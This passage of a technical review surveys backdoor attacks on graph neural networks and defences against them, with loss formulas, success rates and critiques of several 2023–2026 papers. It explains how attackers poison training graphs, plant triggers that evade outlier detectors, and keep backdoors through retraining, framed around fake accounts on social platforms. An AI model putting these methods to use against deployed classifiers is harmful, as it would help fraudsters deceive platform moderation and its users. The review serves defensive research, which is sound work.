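| | RobustGCN | 95.4 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
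| | GNNGuard | 96.9 | 42.6 | 42.3 |

UGBA leads by 20 to 55 points. Dai and colleagues describe the 160 poisoned nodes it needs as "a very small additional cost". But UGBA also requires significant extra access, because the attacker must get into the training data before the platform trains its model. TDGIA and AGIA don't require this.

The columns may also measure different things. Injection attacks generally aim for any wrong label, whereas UGBA aims for one particular label, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts success for TDGIA and AGIA. If any error counts, their 56% against GNNGuard on Flickr is very weak evidence that they work, because an ordinary GNN gets more than half of Flickr's nodes wrong without any attack. If only predictions of class 0 count, the comparison depends on how well Dai and colleagues adapted the two attacks to a goal they weren't designed for.

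A more informative comparison would use UGBA's own triggers on a model trained on clean data. UGBA's generator optimises its triggers to push a GCN towards class 0, whereas SBA's are random patterns, so some of UGBA's triggers might work even on an unpoisoned model. In the experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues reached almost 100% on clean GCNs with one carefully designed neighbour. Dai and colleagues report only clean accuracy for models trained on the clean graph, so their results don't show how much of UGBA's 96.59% depends on the poisoning.

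## Later attack experiments: better-hidden triggers and correct labels

UGBA's attacker relies on false labels, a single target class, planted accounts that only have to pass a similarity check, and a victim who trains an ordinary supervised GNN once. Later attacks drop one or more of these assumptions. Most papers keep the 2023 style of test, in which the targets are missing from the training graph, but change the budgets, labels and victims, so their success rates are rarely comparable.

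### Triggers that don't stand out

The cosine similarity in UGBA's penalty ignores the lengths of the feature vectors, so a planted node can pass the check with feature values far larger than any real node's. According to *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, UGBA's generator tends to produce such nodes. A victim model memorises unusual nodes easily, so a generator optimised for attack success gradually learns to produce them.

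Outlier detection exposes such nodes. The 2024 paper used DOMINANT, a network that compresses and then rebuilds each node's features and links, with larger errors for unusual nodes. On Pubmed, removing the 3% of nodes with the largest errors cut the ASR of both UGBA and GTA from around 90% to zero.

The paper's own attack, DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack), trains the trigger generator against a detector:

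$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big).$$

Here $f_d$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that a node is real, and $\theta_d$ and $\theta_g$ are the weights of the detector and the generator. The detector learns to tell real nodes from planted ones while the generator learns to fool it. $V_s$ contains only typical real nodes, because benchmark graphs already contain outliers, which the generator could otherwise imitate to fool the detector.

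Triggers that blend in are harder for the victim model to learn, so DPGBA adds two terms to the attack loss. One pushes the surrogate's representations of triggered nodes towards each other and towards the target class. The other gives each node the weight $\exp(-p)$, where $p$ is the surrogate's current probability for the target class. A node with $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.41 and a node with $p = 0.1$ gets 0.90, so the generator's training emphasizes the nodes that are hardest to attack. This weighting is meant to help the generator attack target nodes it wasn't trained on.

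The test used UGBA's split, trigger size and three victim designs, with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on ogbn-arxiv. Without a defence, DPGBA's ASR was between 92.6% and 96.7%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of an unattacked model's. This was no real improvement on UGBA, which had a higher ASR on ogbn-arxiv (98.2% against DPGBA's 95.1%). With outlier detection, DPGBA's ASR stayed above 90% on all four datasets, while UGBA's and GTA's fell to zero.

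Later results cast some doubt on how easily outlier detection catches the older attacks. When Li and colleagues tested UGBA on Cora for *Attack by Yourself*, it reached 86.6% with the same kind of filter and 83.1% without. They had poisoned 100 nodes, so even three-node triggers would have added 300 nodes to the graph, and a filter that removes 3% of the graph's nodes can catch only about 75 of them. But the filter also had little effect on UGBA on larger graphs, where this limit doesn't explain the result.

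### Why correct labels make a trigger harder to learn

Dai and colleagues suggested that an attacker could introduce false labels through user reports. That is plausible if a platform copies reports straight into its training data. It is much less so if moderators review them, because a moderator would have to approve a fake account as genuine, and a later audit could find the mistake. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that outsiders can hardly alter such labels at all, since platforms keep them in well-protected internal systems. (Dai co-wrote both papers.)

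A clean-label attack avoids the problem by attaching triggers only to labelled nodes that already belong to the target class. If that class is "trusted", the planted accounts link to accounts that moderators have correctly labelled as trusted, so someone who audits the labels will find nothing wrong.

Correct labels make the attack harder because training does little to teach the model the trigger. Suppose the model gives a training node's label the probability $p$. The usual loss is $-\log p$, and the size of its gradient with respect to that label's score is proportional to $1-p$. A fake account falsely labelled "trusted" might start at $p = 0.05$, so $1-p$ is 0.95, and the trigger is the obvious feature to use because everything else about the account suggests it is fake. A genuinely trusted account might start at $p = 0.95$, so $1-p$ is only 0.05. The gradient is then 19 times smaller,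 and the account's ordinary friends already explain the label.

Zhang and colleagues showed the effect by restricting older attacks to correctly labelled nodes. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, ASR was 71.1% for UGBA, 64.2% for DPGBA and 38.4% for GTA. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed none of these rates by more than half a point. ERBA, a 2022 clean-label attack that uses random graphs as triggers, scored 22.2%, roughly the share of Pubmed nodes that seem to end up in the target class without any attack.

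They also measured which nodes mattered most to the model's prediction for each poisoned node. On Cora, trigger nodes made up 44.3% of the five most important nodes under UGBA, 34.7% under DPGBA, 22.6% under GTA and 15.1% under ERBA. The attacks' success rates on Cora follow the same order.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If triggers make up a share $\gamma < 1/2$ of a node's $k$ most important neighbours, the probability that the model assigns the node to the target class is at most

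$$\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tfrac12-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mathbf{W}\mu_t - \mathbf{W}\mu_i\rVert^2}{2dS^2\,\lVert\mathbf{W}\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\mu_i$ are the average features of the target class and the node's own class, $\mathbf{W}$ is the model's weight matrix, $d$ is the number of features and $S$ is the largest value a feature can take. The bound is too loose to explain much. Since no feature exceeds $S$, everything in the fraction apart from $k(\tfrac12-\gamma)^2$ comes to at most 2. For UGBA's 44.3% and five neighbours, the bound can't be lower than about 0.97, which rules out almost nothing. The experiments are much better evidence.

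### Two attacks that leave labels alone

Both of the main clean-label attacks start from labelled nodes that are hard for the model to classify. When the model gives the correct class a probability of $p = 0.5$, the cross-entropy gradient on that class's logit is ten times larger than at $p = 0.95$, which leaves more room for training to link the trigger to the label.

*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes CGBA, which picks uncertain nodes with few links and changes some of their features to raise the model's confidence in the target class. Across three datasets and four GNN designs, the best result was 100% ASR against GraphSAGE, with a loss of clean accuracy of at most 0.5%. CGBA needs different access from UGBA because the attacker has to edit existing nodes.

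BA-Logic, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, adds nodes and leaves existing profiles alone, as UGBA does. It scores each labelled node of the target class by

$$U(v) = \big(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\big) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v)\,\log p(y_j \mid v),$$

and poisons the nodes with the highest scores. The first term is high when a clean GCN doubts the correct label, and the second when its probabilities are spread over many classes. UGBA was designed to choose typical nodes, so the reasoning has reversed. A typical member of the target class would be a waste here, because the model can already classify it without the trigger.

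BA-Logic then trains its generator to make the trigger important to the prediction. It measures a node's importance by how much the target-class score would change if that node's features changed slightly. For each triggered node, the loss adds a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\ T - (\text{importance of trigger nodes} - \text{importance of clean nodes})\big).$$

Suppose the margin $T$ is 0.5, the trigger's total importance is 0.9 and the clean nodes' total is 0.6. The difference is 0.3, which is 0.2 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.2. Without a margin, the generator could raise the trigger's importance indefinitely and damage the model's accuracy. The researchers found that graphs with more links per node need a larger $T$, because more genuine neighbours compete with the trigger.

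Zhang and colleagues held out a random half of the nodes, used half of those as targets, and attacked GCN, GAT and GIN models. ASR ranged from 94.9% to 100% on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and ogbn-arxiv, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.4 points. On Pubmed, the older attacks' scores in this comparison almost exactly match their scores with 100 poisoned nodes, so the budget was probably also 100. That is more than the 40 that UGBA used with false labels, though BA-Logic may need fewer than 100.

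The attack doesn't depend on homophily, since its ASR was at least 93.7% on four graphs in which linked nodes tend to differ. GraphSAGE was slightly more resistant than other designs, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because sampling dilutes the trigger.

Attacks converted to use clean labels are a poor substitute for BA-Logic for testing a defence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), for example, reports at most 18.1% ASR for clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA after its defence, but those versions were already weak before the defence was applied.

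### Choosing among several labels

A platform may use more than two labels, and an attacker may want a different label for each account. The simplest extension of UGBA trains a separate generator for every target class. When Li and colleagues tried this on Flickr, ASR fell from 99.7% with one target class to 65.5% with three and 24.7% with all seven.

Li and colleagues' alternative, EUMC (effective and unnoticeable multi-category attack), takes its triggers from the graph itself. It starts with hundreds of small subgraphs from the training data, attaches each one to the nodes to be poisoned, and measures the average change in a clean GCN's probability for every class. A subgraph that raises a class's probability by more than 0.2 becomes a candidate trigger for that class. The attack keeps the best 40 candidates per class and then optimises them. For each target, it picks the trigger with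 the most similar features and links the target to the trigger nodes that resemble it most.

Real features mattered more than real links. On Flickr, the full method had an ASR of 89.4%, compared with 82.0% when it started from random links and 61.5% when it started from random features.

The test held out 20% of the nodes, as in 2023, but allowed far more poisoning. The table gives averages over all target classes and three victim designs.

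| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 97.4 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 90.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Facebook pages | 4 | 100 | 91.7 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 90.4 | 44.5 | 45.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 83.8 | 65.3 | 64.8 |

When ASR is averaged over all $K$ target classes, a trigger that has no effect scores $1/K$, because the model's prediction for each node stays the same and matches exactly one target class. SBA's scores equal this baseline, at 14.3% with seven classes, 25% with four and 33.3% with three. Correcting for the baseline as in the previous section lowers EUMC's score from 96.4% to about 94.6% on Pubmed and from 90.6% to about 86% on Bitcoin.

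Another problem with the Bitcoin result is that clean accuracy is 78.3% for every attack and nearly every defence, which probably means that the model gives almost all clean nodes the most common label. A backdoor in such a model is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a working fraud detector.

The budgets are also larger than they look, since 100 false labels on Cora equal roughly a fifth of the genuine ones. Because EUMC selects subgraphs that already shift a clean model's predictions, some of its success may not be due to poisoning.

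### A trigger in the account's own profile

UGBA, DPGBA, BA-Logic and EUMC all need at least one link between the target and a planted node. ABARC, the attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses no planted nodes and instead changes some of the target's own features. The paper gives newly enrolled users of a social network as an example of the inductive setting.

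For each node, an explanation tool ranks the features by their importance to the prediction. ABARC sets the top 30% to the same value. The node's new features must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the old ones, every value must stay within the range found in real data, and whole-number features must stay whole numbers. In the researchers' example, a paper has ten features, each showing whether a certain word appears in it. The attack sets three of them to 1, leaving a similarity of 0.82.

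Neighbours dilute this kind of trigger too, so ABARC also cuts the target's links to neighbours whose similarity to it is below 0.5. This step doesn't apply to an account with no links. A GCN roughly averages an account's features with those of its friends before applying any weights. In a plain average, a pattern in the account's own features makes up a quarter of the result if the account has three friends, a hundredth if it has 99, and all of it if it has none.

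GraphSAGE keeps an account's own features separate from its friends' features, so friends don't dilute them in the first round. In the toy model, a newcomer with a value of 0.2 and no friends scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If poisoning has trained the model to add twice the value of a pattern in the account's own profile, a pattern value of 1 raises the score to 1.4. A feature trigger could therefore work as soon as the account is registered, whereas a planted friend has no effect until it is linked to the account.

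An attacker's options for placing a trigger depend on the platform. VK's recommender uses only three profile features, and Facebook's graph-based classifier doesn't use an account's own features, so a trigger there would have to be in the account's graph neighborhood.

Dong and colleagues tested ABARC on Cora, Citeseer and Flickr, holding out a random 20% of the nodes and placing triggers on half of those. ASR ranged from 95.9% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.85 points. The attack still changes labels, and the attacker has access to 5% of the data, which is about 135 nodes on Cora and 4,500 on Flickr. UGBA's budgets were 10 nodes on Cora and 80 on Flickr.

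The test nodes were new to the model but already had links, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the attack works on an account with no links. One hint is that an older feature-based attack in the same comparison did about ten points better against GraphSAGE than against the GCN on Cora (83.8% to 73.8%) and Citeseer (52.0% to 40.5%), as one would expect if mixing in neighbours weakens the trigger. There was no such difference on Flickr.

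### Victims who train differently

UGBA's surrogate and its victims all learn from labels in the same way, but some GNNs are trained differently. Contrastive learning first trains a model without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same node, then adds a classifier. Prompt learning freezes a pre-trained GNN and trains a few extra inputs that adapt it to a new task.

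Triggers designed for supervised training transfer badly to these models. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that on Pubmed, UGBA had an ASR of 92.5% against a supervised model and 38.2% against a prompt-based one. DPGBA's ASR fell from 92.6% to 19.6%.

The CP-GBA attack begins with real subgraphs around nodes of the target class. It groups these subgraphs by similarity and keeps a small set of representatives as triggers. It then optimises the triggers against a frozen GNN, alternating between updating the triggers and updating the prompts and classifier. On Cora, 20 different triggers were enough, and the attack success rate levelled off at five nodes per trigger.

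Liu and Li held out 20% of the nodes and averaged the results over supervised, contrastive and prompt-based victim models. CP-GBA's ASR was 96% on Cora and Pubmed, 94% on Facebook pages and 92% on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 63% to 70% for UGBA. Clean accuracy was only 48% to 71%, mainly because the average includes prompt-based models that are inaccurate even without an attack. One of them had an accuracy of 43.3% on Pubmed, which has just three classes.

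The researchers credit prompt learning for the transfer, and offer a proof that some "bridge graph" always exists that would make a frozen model give the desired output. But the proof doesn't show that a five-node trigger can produce such a graph. When they optimised the triggers by ordinary supervised training on Cora instead, ASR was still 83.7%, compared with 63% for UGBA. One of the three prompt methods did worse than supervised training, at 73.8%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from starting with real subgraphs.

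The attacker's training was also more similar to the victims' than the description suggests. Liu and Li pre-trained the attacker's frozen GNN on Cora with a contrastive method called GRACE, which was also one of the victims' methods. The prompt-based victims were pre-trained on Cora too.

### Which results can be compared

Five of these attacks were tested on Cora alongside UGBA. The table shows ASR without a defence. The BA-Logic and ABARC rows show results against a GCN, and the other rows show averages over several victim models.

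| Attack | ASR (%) | UGBA in the same test (%) | Main differences from the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | 96.7 | 95.1 | None on Cora |
| BA-Logic | 98.5 | 68.3 | Correct labels, half of the nodes held out |
| EUMC | 97.4 | 83.1 | 100 poisoned nodes, seven target classes |
| ABARC | 95.9 | 93.7 | Access to 5% of the data, no planted nodes |
| CP-GBA | 96 | 63 | Contrastive and prompt-based victims included |

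The new attacks all have ASRs between 95% and 99%, so we can't rank them by ASR. UGBA's ASR ranges from 63% to 95% depending on the test, which better shows how much each assumption matters. Correct labels and unfamiliar training methods lower it most. Comparing BA-Logic with CP-GBA, for example, would need a new experiment, since neither paper includes the other's attack.

In every row, the test nodes were absent from training but chosen at random, as in the 2023 test, so on average they have about as many links as other nodes.

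### Attacks from the second half of 2026

Two recent attacks relax further assumptions but give the attacker more control elsewhere. STAG, from *Trojaning the Alignment* (August 2026), targets large models that match each node's position in the graph with a text about it, such as a user's biography. The labels stay correct and the planted nodes carry readable text, but the attacker must supply the language component that the victim builds on. A likely reason is that, in the paper's preliminary tests, an attack through the graph alone reached at most 42.7% ASR, and one through the text alone at most 31.4%.

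*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the victim trains only once. It studies continual learning, in which a model keeps updating on new tasks while other techniques stop it from forgetting old ones. The attack shapes the trigger so that learning it changes the model's weights in much the same direction as learning the genuine task, so the techniques that preserve the old tasks also preserve the backdoor.

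In the harder version of the test, the model had to choose among all the classes it had learned so far. On CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, it learned 70 classes in 35 steps, and the attacker could interfere only with the first step. BadGCL's final ASR was 95% to 100% across three datasets and two learning methods, with clean accuracy within two points of an unattacked model. UGBA, GTA (DPGBA's predecessor) and other attacks designed for one-off training had final ASRs of 3% to 7%.

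These results do not establish that updates normally remove a backdoor. In one of the CoraFull runs, the model attacked with UGBA finished with a clean accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 78.1% for an unattacked model. A model that has forgotten most of its real classes would probably forget a trigger too. BadGCL's attacker also controls the whole first round of training, including the loss function, whereas UGBA's attacker normally only poisons data.

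The updates in this test add new classes, while a social network mostly gets new accounts with the same few labels. VK retrains from scratch, which would erase the old weights, but the new model could learn the backdoor again if the poisoned nodes were still in the training data.

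## Defence experiments on unseen nodes

An engineer who wants to defend a platform against a backdoor starts with a poisoned training graph and little other information. They don't know which nodes the attacker poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which label is the target class. They still have to train a model on that graph and use it on new nodes, some of which will carry triggers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, write the goal as

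$$\min_f \sum_{v \in V_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(f(v), y_v\big) \;-\; \sum_{v \in V_{\text{trig}}} \ell\big(f(v), y_t\big).$$

Both sums run over nodes that arrive after training. The first is low when the model labels clean nodes correctly. The second has a minus sign, so the total is lower when the model keeps triggered nodes out of the target class $y_t$.

Engineers can clean the training data, train the model to unlearn the trigger, or filter new nodes as they arrive. The four defences below combine these methods differently, and all are supported by experiments rather than formal certificates.

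| Defence | Cleans the training graph | Trains against the trigger | Filters new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD (2024) | Finds poisoned nodes but keeps them | Yes | No |
| SimGuard (2025) | Removes triggers | No | Yes |
| PRAETORIAN (May 2026) | Removes triggers and poisoned nodes | Yes | No |
| CoGBD (May 2026) | Cuts the links of suspected triggers | Yes | No |

Even perfect cleaning of the training graph does not fully stop a backdoor attack. Zhang and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger, trained a GCN on the rest of the graph and then attached triggers to new nodes. ASR was 34.72% on Cora, where random guessing would give 14.29%, and 5.4% on ogbn-arxiv, where it would give 2.5%. DPGBA's planted nodes can imitate the usual neighbours of the target class, so they have some effect on any model. The experiment also shows how much the poisoning adds, which attack papers rarely measure.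 With the triggers left in the training graph, ASR was 97.72% on Cora and 95.63% on ogbn-arxiv.

Prune worked better against GTA when it also filtered new nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* applied Prune only to the training graph, and GTA still succeeded on 58.40% of its targets on Cora. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* also pruned the links of new nodes, and GTA succeeded on 5.33%, though the two experiments differed in other settings too.

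### Dropping links at random

RIGBD, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, uses the fact that a backdoor stops working without its trigger. In the toy model, deleting the link to the planted friend lowers the score of the account with three genuine friends from 0.3 back to −0.2 and restores its original label. A genuine account whose friends have similar values keeps roughly the same score whichever friends it loses.

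The method has five steps.

1. *Train on the poisoned graph.* This first GNN ignores each node's own features and predicts from its neighbours alone, which keeps the predictions for clean nodes steadier in the next step.
2. *Drop links.* Delete every link with probability $\beta = 0.5$ and predict again. Repeat this $K = 20$ times. If a node loses all its links in some round, restore them for that round.
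3. *Score the nodes.* Add up how far each new prediction $\mathbf{p}_v^k$ is from the original $\mathbf{p}_v$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:
$$s(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\big(\mathbf{p}_v, \mathbf{p}_v^k\big).$$
4. *Pick the suspects.* Rank the labelled nodes by score. The label of the top node is the suspected target class. Go down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treat everything above them as poisoned.
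5. *Retrain.* Train a new GNN normally on the other labelled nodes, while lowering the probability it gives to the target class on the suspects.

Deleting links one at a time is simpler but took 42.56 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten random rounds. It also failed when two links joined the trigger to its target, because the second link kept the trigger connected.

Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD on six datasets against the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks, with 20% of the nodes held out. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 75% and 100%. With RIGBD, it was never above 0.34%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. On graphs with no attack, RIGBD lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

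Much of the defence's effect comes from the retraining step. When the researchers weakened the detector until it found only 17.4% of DPGBA's poisoned nodes on ogbn-arxiv, retraining still brought ASR down to 1.86%. When they instead removed the detected nodes and trained the model normally, ASR was around 80%. The undetected triggers resemble the detected ones, so a model that unlearns the detected ones largely unlearns the rest.

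Zhang and colleagues did not test RIGBD against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Triggers that resemble each other

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* found that each attack's triggers on Cora were similar across targets, although attack papers describe their generators as producing a different trigger for every target. Almost all the nodes planted by GTA and DPGBA had nearly the same features. UGBA's planted nodes varied more, because each one has to resemble its target, but they were still much more alike than real nodes are. Within each attack, the planted nodes also tended to have the same number of links.

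The paper's defence, SimGuard, turns this into a detector.

1. *Find clusters.* Group nodes with nearly identical features, using a clustering method called DBSCAN. If all the nodes in a group also have the same number of links, mark them as triggers.
2. *Find the remaining triggers.* Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds node features, on the other nodes. Take the 10% that it rebuilds best as a clean reference set. Measure every node's average distance from this set, sort the distances and mark the nodes above the largest gap.
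3. *Train a filter.* Use the marked triggers and the reference set to train a small network that separates the two kinds of node.
4. *Apply the filter* to the training graph and later to new nodes, and remove the triggers.

The third step exists because the full search is too slow to repeat whenever the graph changes. The paper estimates running time only as a formula. Clustering time can grow with the square of the number of nodes, and the second step's time does too if the reference set is always 10% of the graph.

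The tests covered SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six datasets. On ogbn-arxiv, SimGuard cut DPGBA's ASR from 92.57% to zero, while clean accuracy rose from 65.09% to 66.30%. On Cora, the results against SBA, GTA and UGBA were identical, with an ASR of 5.78% and a clean accuracy of 84.44%. The results would match if SimGuard removed every trigger and left the same clean graph each time. The 5.78% would then be nodes that a clean model puts in the target class anyway.

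The same reasoning explains why SimGuard barely lowered DPGBA's ASR on Flickr, from 87.11% to 86.08%, even though 99.78% of the targets returned to their earlier predictions. The clean model must already have put about 86% of these nodes in the target class. By the baseline correction given earlier, the attack changed the label of only about 7% of the others, so SimGuard had little to undo.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* also tested an attacker who knows about SimGuard and penalises similarity between triggers during training. In eight of nine settings, ASR after the defence was below 6%. In the ninth, on Cora, it was 81.8%, yet 94.8% of the targets reportedly recovered their earlier predictions. These figures can hardly both be right, because a clean model puts about 6% of such nodes in the target class. The paper concludes that an attacker can't easily get around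 SimGuard without giving up much of the attack's success. That conclusion calls for caution, because the Cora exception is unexplained and the test changed only the loss function of existing generators, not their design.

### Escaping the target class or recovering the old label

Under ASR, a defence succeeds whenever a triggered node is classified outside the target class. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* argues for a stricter standard, in which the node must also recover the label it would have had without the trigger. Its defence recovery rate (DRR) is the share of target nodes that meet this standard.

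Retraining methods such as RIGBD can do very well by the first standard and badly by the second. They teach the model that a node with the trigger does not belong to the target class, but not where it does belong. Suppose the trigger drowns out everything else about the node, and the model is equally likely to choose any of the other $K-1$ classes. If a share $\rho$ of the targets belonged to the target class before the attack, the expected recovery rate is

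$$\mathbb{E}[\text{DRR}] = \frac{1-\rho}{K-1}.$$

With classes of equal size, $\rho$ and the whole expression both equal $1/K$, which is no better than guessing. The paper compared this value with experiments on a version of RIGBD that received a perfect list of poisoned nodes. The table shows recovery rates under UGBA, in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Formula, equal classes | RIGBD with perfect detection | SimGuard |
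|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 100.0 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 33.3 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Flickr | 7 | 14.3 | 77.4 | 99.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 99.0 |

RIGBD's ASR in these four tests was at most 1.35%, so it almost always kept attacked nodes out of the target class. On ogbn-arxiv, however, it nearly always assigned them to another wrong class. The results on Pubmed and Flickr show that the formula is only a rough guide. Against SBA, whose random triggers hide less of the node's own information, the same version of RIGBD recovered 86.2% of targets on ogbn-arxiv. SimGuard recovers nearly all targets because it removes the trigger before the model makes its prediction.

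(The printed formula for DRR counts any node that avoids the target class both before and after the attack. Under that definition RIGBD would have scored close to 100% on ogbn-arxiv, so the experiments must have compared the two predictions, as the text describes.)

On ogbn-arxiv, a node that recovers its earlier prediction still has about a one-in-three chance of being misclassified, because a clean model is about 67% accurate.

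With only two labels, the standards nearly coincide for the attacker's own accounts, because a fake account that is not labelled "trusted" must be labelled "fake", which is correct. The standards differ for genuine accounts. A retrained model has learned that the trigger means "not trusted", so it would probably label a trusted account "fake" if that account acquired the trigger. ASR either excludes this error or counts it as a success for the defence.

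### Correlation inside the trigger, influence on the target

PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, is based on the fact that any trigger must outweigh a node's genuine neighbours to change its label. A trigger can do this either through several planted nodes acting together or through a few with unusually strong effects, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

The internal score hides a node's features and asks an autoencoder to rebuild them from the surrounding nodes. Planted nodes that share a pattern are easy to rebuild, so a small error is suspicious. This reverses ordinary outlier detection, in which a large error is suspicious. The external score uses a classifier trained on the poisoned graph. It hides one node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change:

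$$S_{\text{ext}}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Big(\text{KL}\big(\mathbf{p}_u, \bar{\mathbf{p}}_u\big) + \text{JS}\big(\mathbf{p}_u, \bar{\mathbf{p}}_u\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_u$ and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_u$ are the predictions for neighbour $u$ before and after, and JS is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

PRAETORIAN then combines the scores and passes them along links, so that a suspicious trigger raises the score of the labelled node it is attached to. It ranks the labelled nodes, finds the largest gap within the top 10% and selects the nodes above the gap. If fewer than five of those share a label, it does nothing. Otherwise it treats that label as the target class, continues down the ranking until three nodes in a row have other labels, and searches around the suspects for the triggers. It then removes the suspects and the triggers from the graph and trains a new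 model, with an extra term that pushes the model away from predicting the target class for the removed nodes.

The paper reports results for nine attacks and four datasets, but only SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA were run on all four datasets. The other five are adaptive attacks designed against PRAETORIAN. Across the 16 combinations of standard attack and dataset, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%, with a maximum of 3.67%. Average clean accuracy rose from 67.89% to 68.83%, compared with 69.45% for models trained on clean graphs.

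Both scores are necessary. On ogbn-arxiv, using only the internal score left GTA with an ASR of 95.99%, and using only the external score left UGBA with 99.06%. Retraining matters as much as it does for RIGBD. PRAETORIAN found 91% of trigger nodes on average, but removing them and training normally still left an average ASR of 66.07%. Ogbn-arxiv had 565 poisoned nodes, so missing 9% would leave about 50, which may be enough for the model to learn the trigger.

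This process is slow, taking about 27 minutes on ogbn-arxiv, nearly all of it spent hiding nodes one by one to compute the scores. A faster version that recomputes only the affected neighbourhood cuts detection time to 5% of the original.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* has the most thorough tests against informed attackers. In the strictest test, the attacker had a full copy of the defence, PRAETORIAN, and used it to design triggers on Cora. ASR was 98.09% without PRAETORIAN and zero with it, but the attack also reduced the undefended model's clean accuracy to 71.56%, which an engineer might notice. Single-node triggers with correct labels were more effective against PRAETORIAN. With ten poisoned nodes, the defence reduced the ASR of a version of DPGBA using such triggers from 53.74% to 18.09%, because it found only about a quarter of them. For UGBA modified in the same way, ASR fell from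 92.18% to 6.76%.

The defence failed against one kind of attack, in which the attacker plants many nodes with noisy features and poisons many targets. This can keep ASR above 80% on Cora, but it changes the graph conspicuously and usually lowers clean accuracy. The minimum of five suspects is another limit, since an attacker who could build a backdoor from four poisoned nodes would never set off the defence. Raising the minimum to 11 on Cora increased average ASR from 0.40% to 46.19%.

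### Triggers in the profile

Deleting links does not remove a trigger placed in the target node's own features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* shows this with SPEAR, an attack that changes about 2% of a node's features and none of its links. Against the RIGBD defence, SPEAR's attack success rate (ASR) was 62.28% on Cora and 96.61% on ogbn-arxiv.

The paper's defence, CoGBD, looks for an effect that both kinds of trigger may share. It defines a node's feature-based homophily as the similarity between its own features and the combined features of its neighbours:

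$$H(v) = \text{sim}\big(\mathbf{x}_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{\mathbf{x}_u : u \in N(v)\}\big).$$

On ogbn-arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.81 to 0.83, while poisoned nodes averaged 0.09 under SPEAR, 0.53 under DPGBA and 0.71 under UGBA. On Flickr under SPEAR, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.32 and 0.31.

The paper also offers a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers this similarity, but the proof assumes most of the conclusion. For subgraph triggers, it assumes that attaching the trigger makes the node less similar to its neighbourhood. For feature triggers, it assumes that the neighbours point away from the target class, which is reasonable when the attacker falsifies labels but doubtful for a clean-label attack, because nodes of the target class probably have neighbours in that class too.

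CoGBD first trains an autoencoder to rebuild each node's features $\mathbf{x}_v$ and its neighbours' combined features $\mathbf{m}_v$. A node's error is

$$e_v = \lVert \mathbf{x}_v - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_v \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{m}_v - \hat{\mathbf{m}}_v \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \mathbf{x}_v - \hat{\mathbf{m}}_v \rVert^2,$$

where hats mark the rebuilt versions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are adjustable weights. The last term is large when a node doesn't match its surroundings. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the links of suspected triggers and trains the model away from the given labels of suspected poisoned nodes, with more weight on the more suspicious ones. (As printed, the formula for suspicion falls as the error rises, which is probably a slip.)

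CoGBD was tested against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR on four datasets. The highest attack success rate with CoGBD was 7.27%, for SPEAR on Pubmed, down from 92.84%. The rest were below 3%, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. CoGBD scores all nodes together instead of hiding them one at a time, so it should need much less computation than PRAETORIAN on a large graph.

None of the four attacks in the main experiments is designed to evade CoGBD. UGBA comes closest with its similarity penalty, but CoGBD still found all of UGBA's triggers and 91% of its poisoned nodes on ogbn-arxiv. An attack optimised directly for a small $e_v$ would be a harder test.

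### The same defence in four tests

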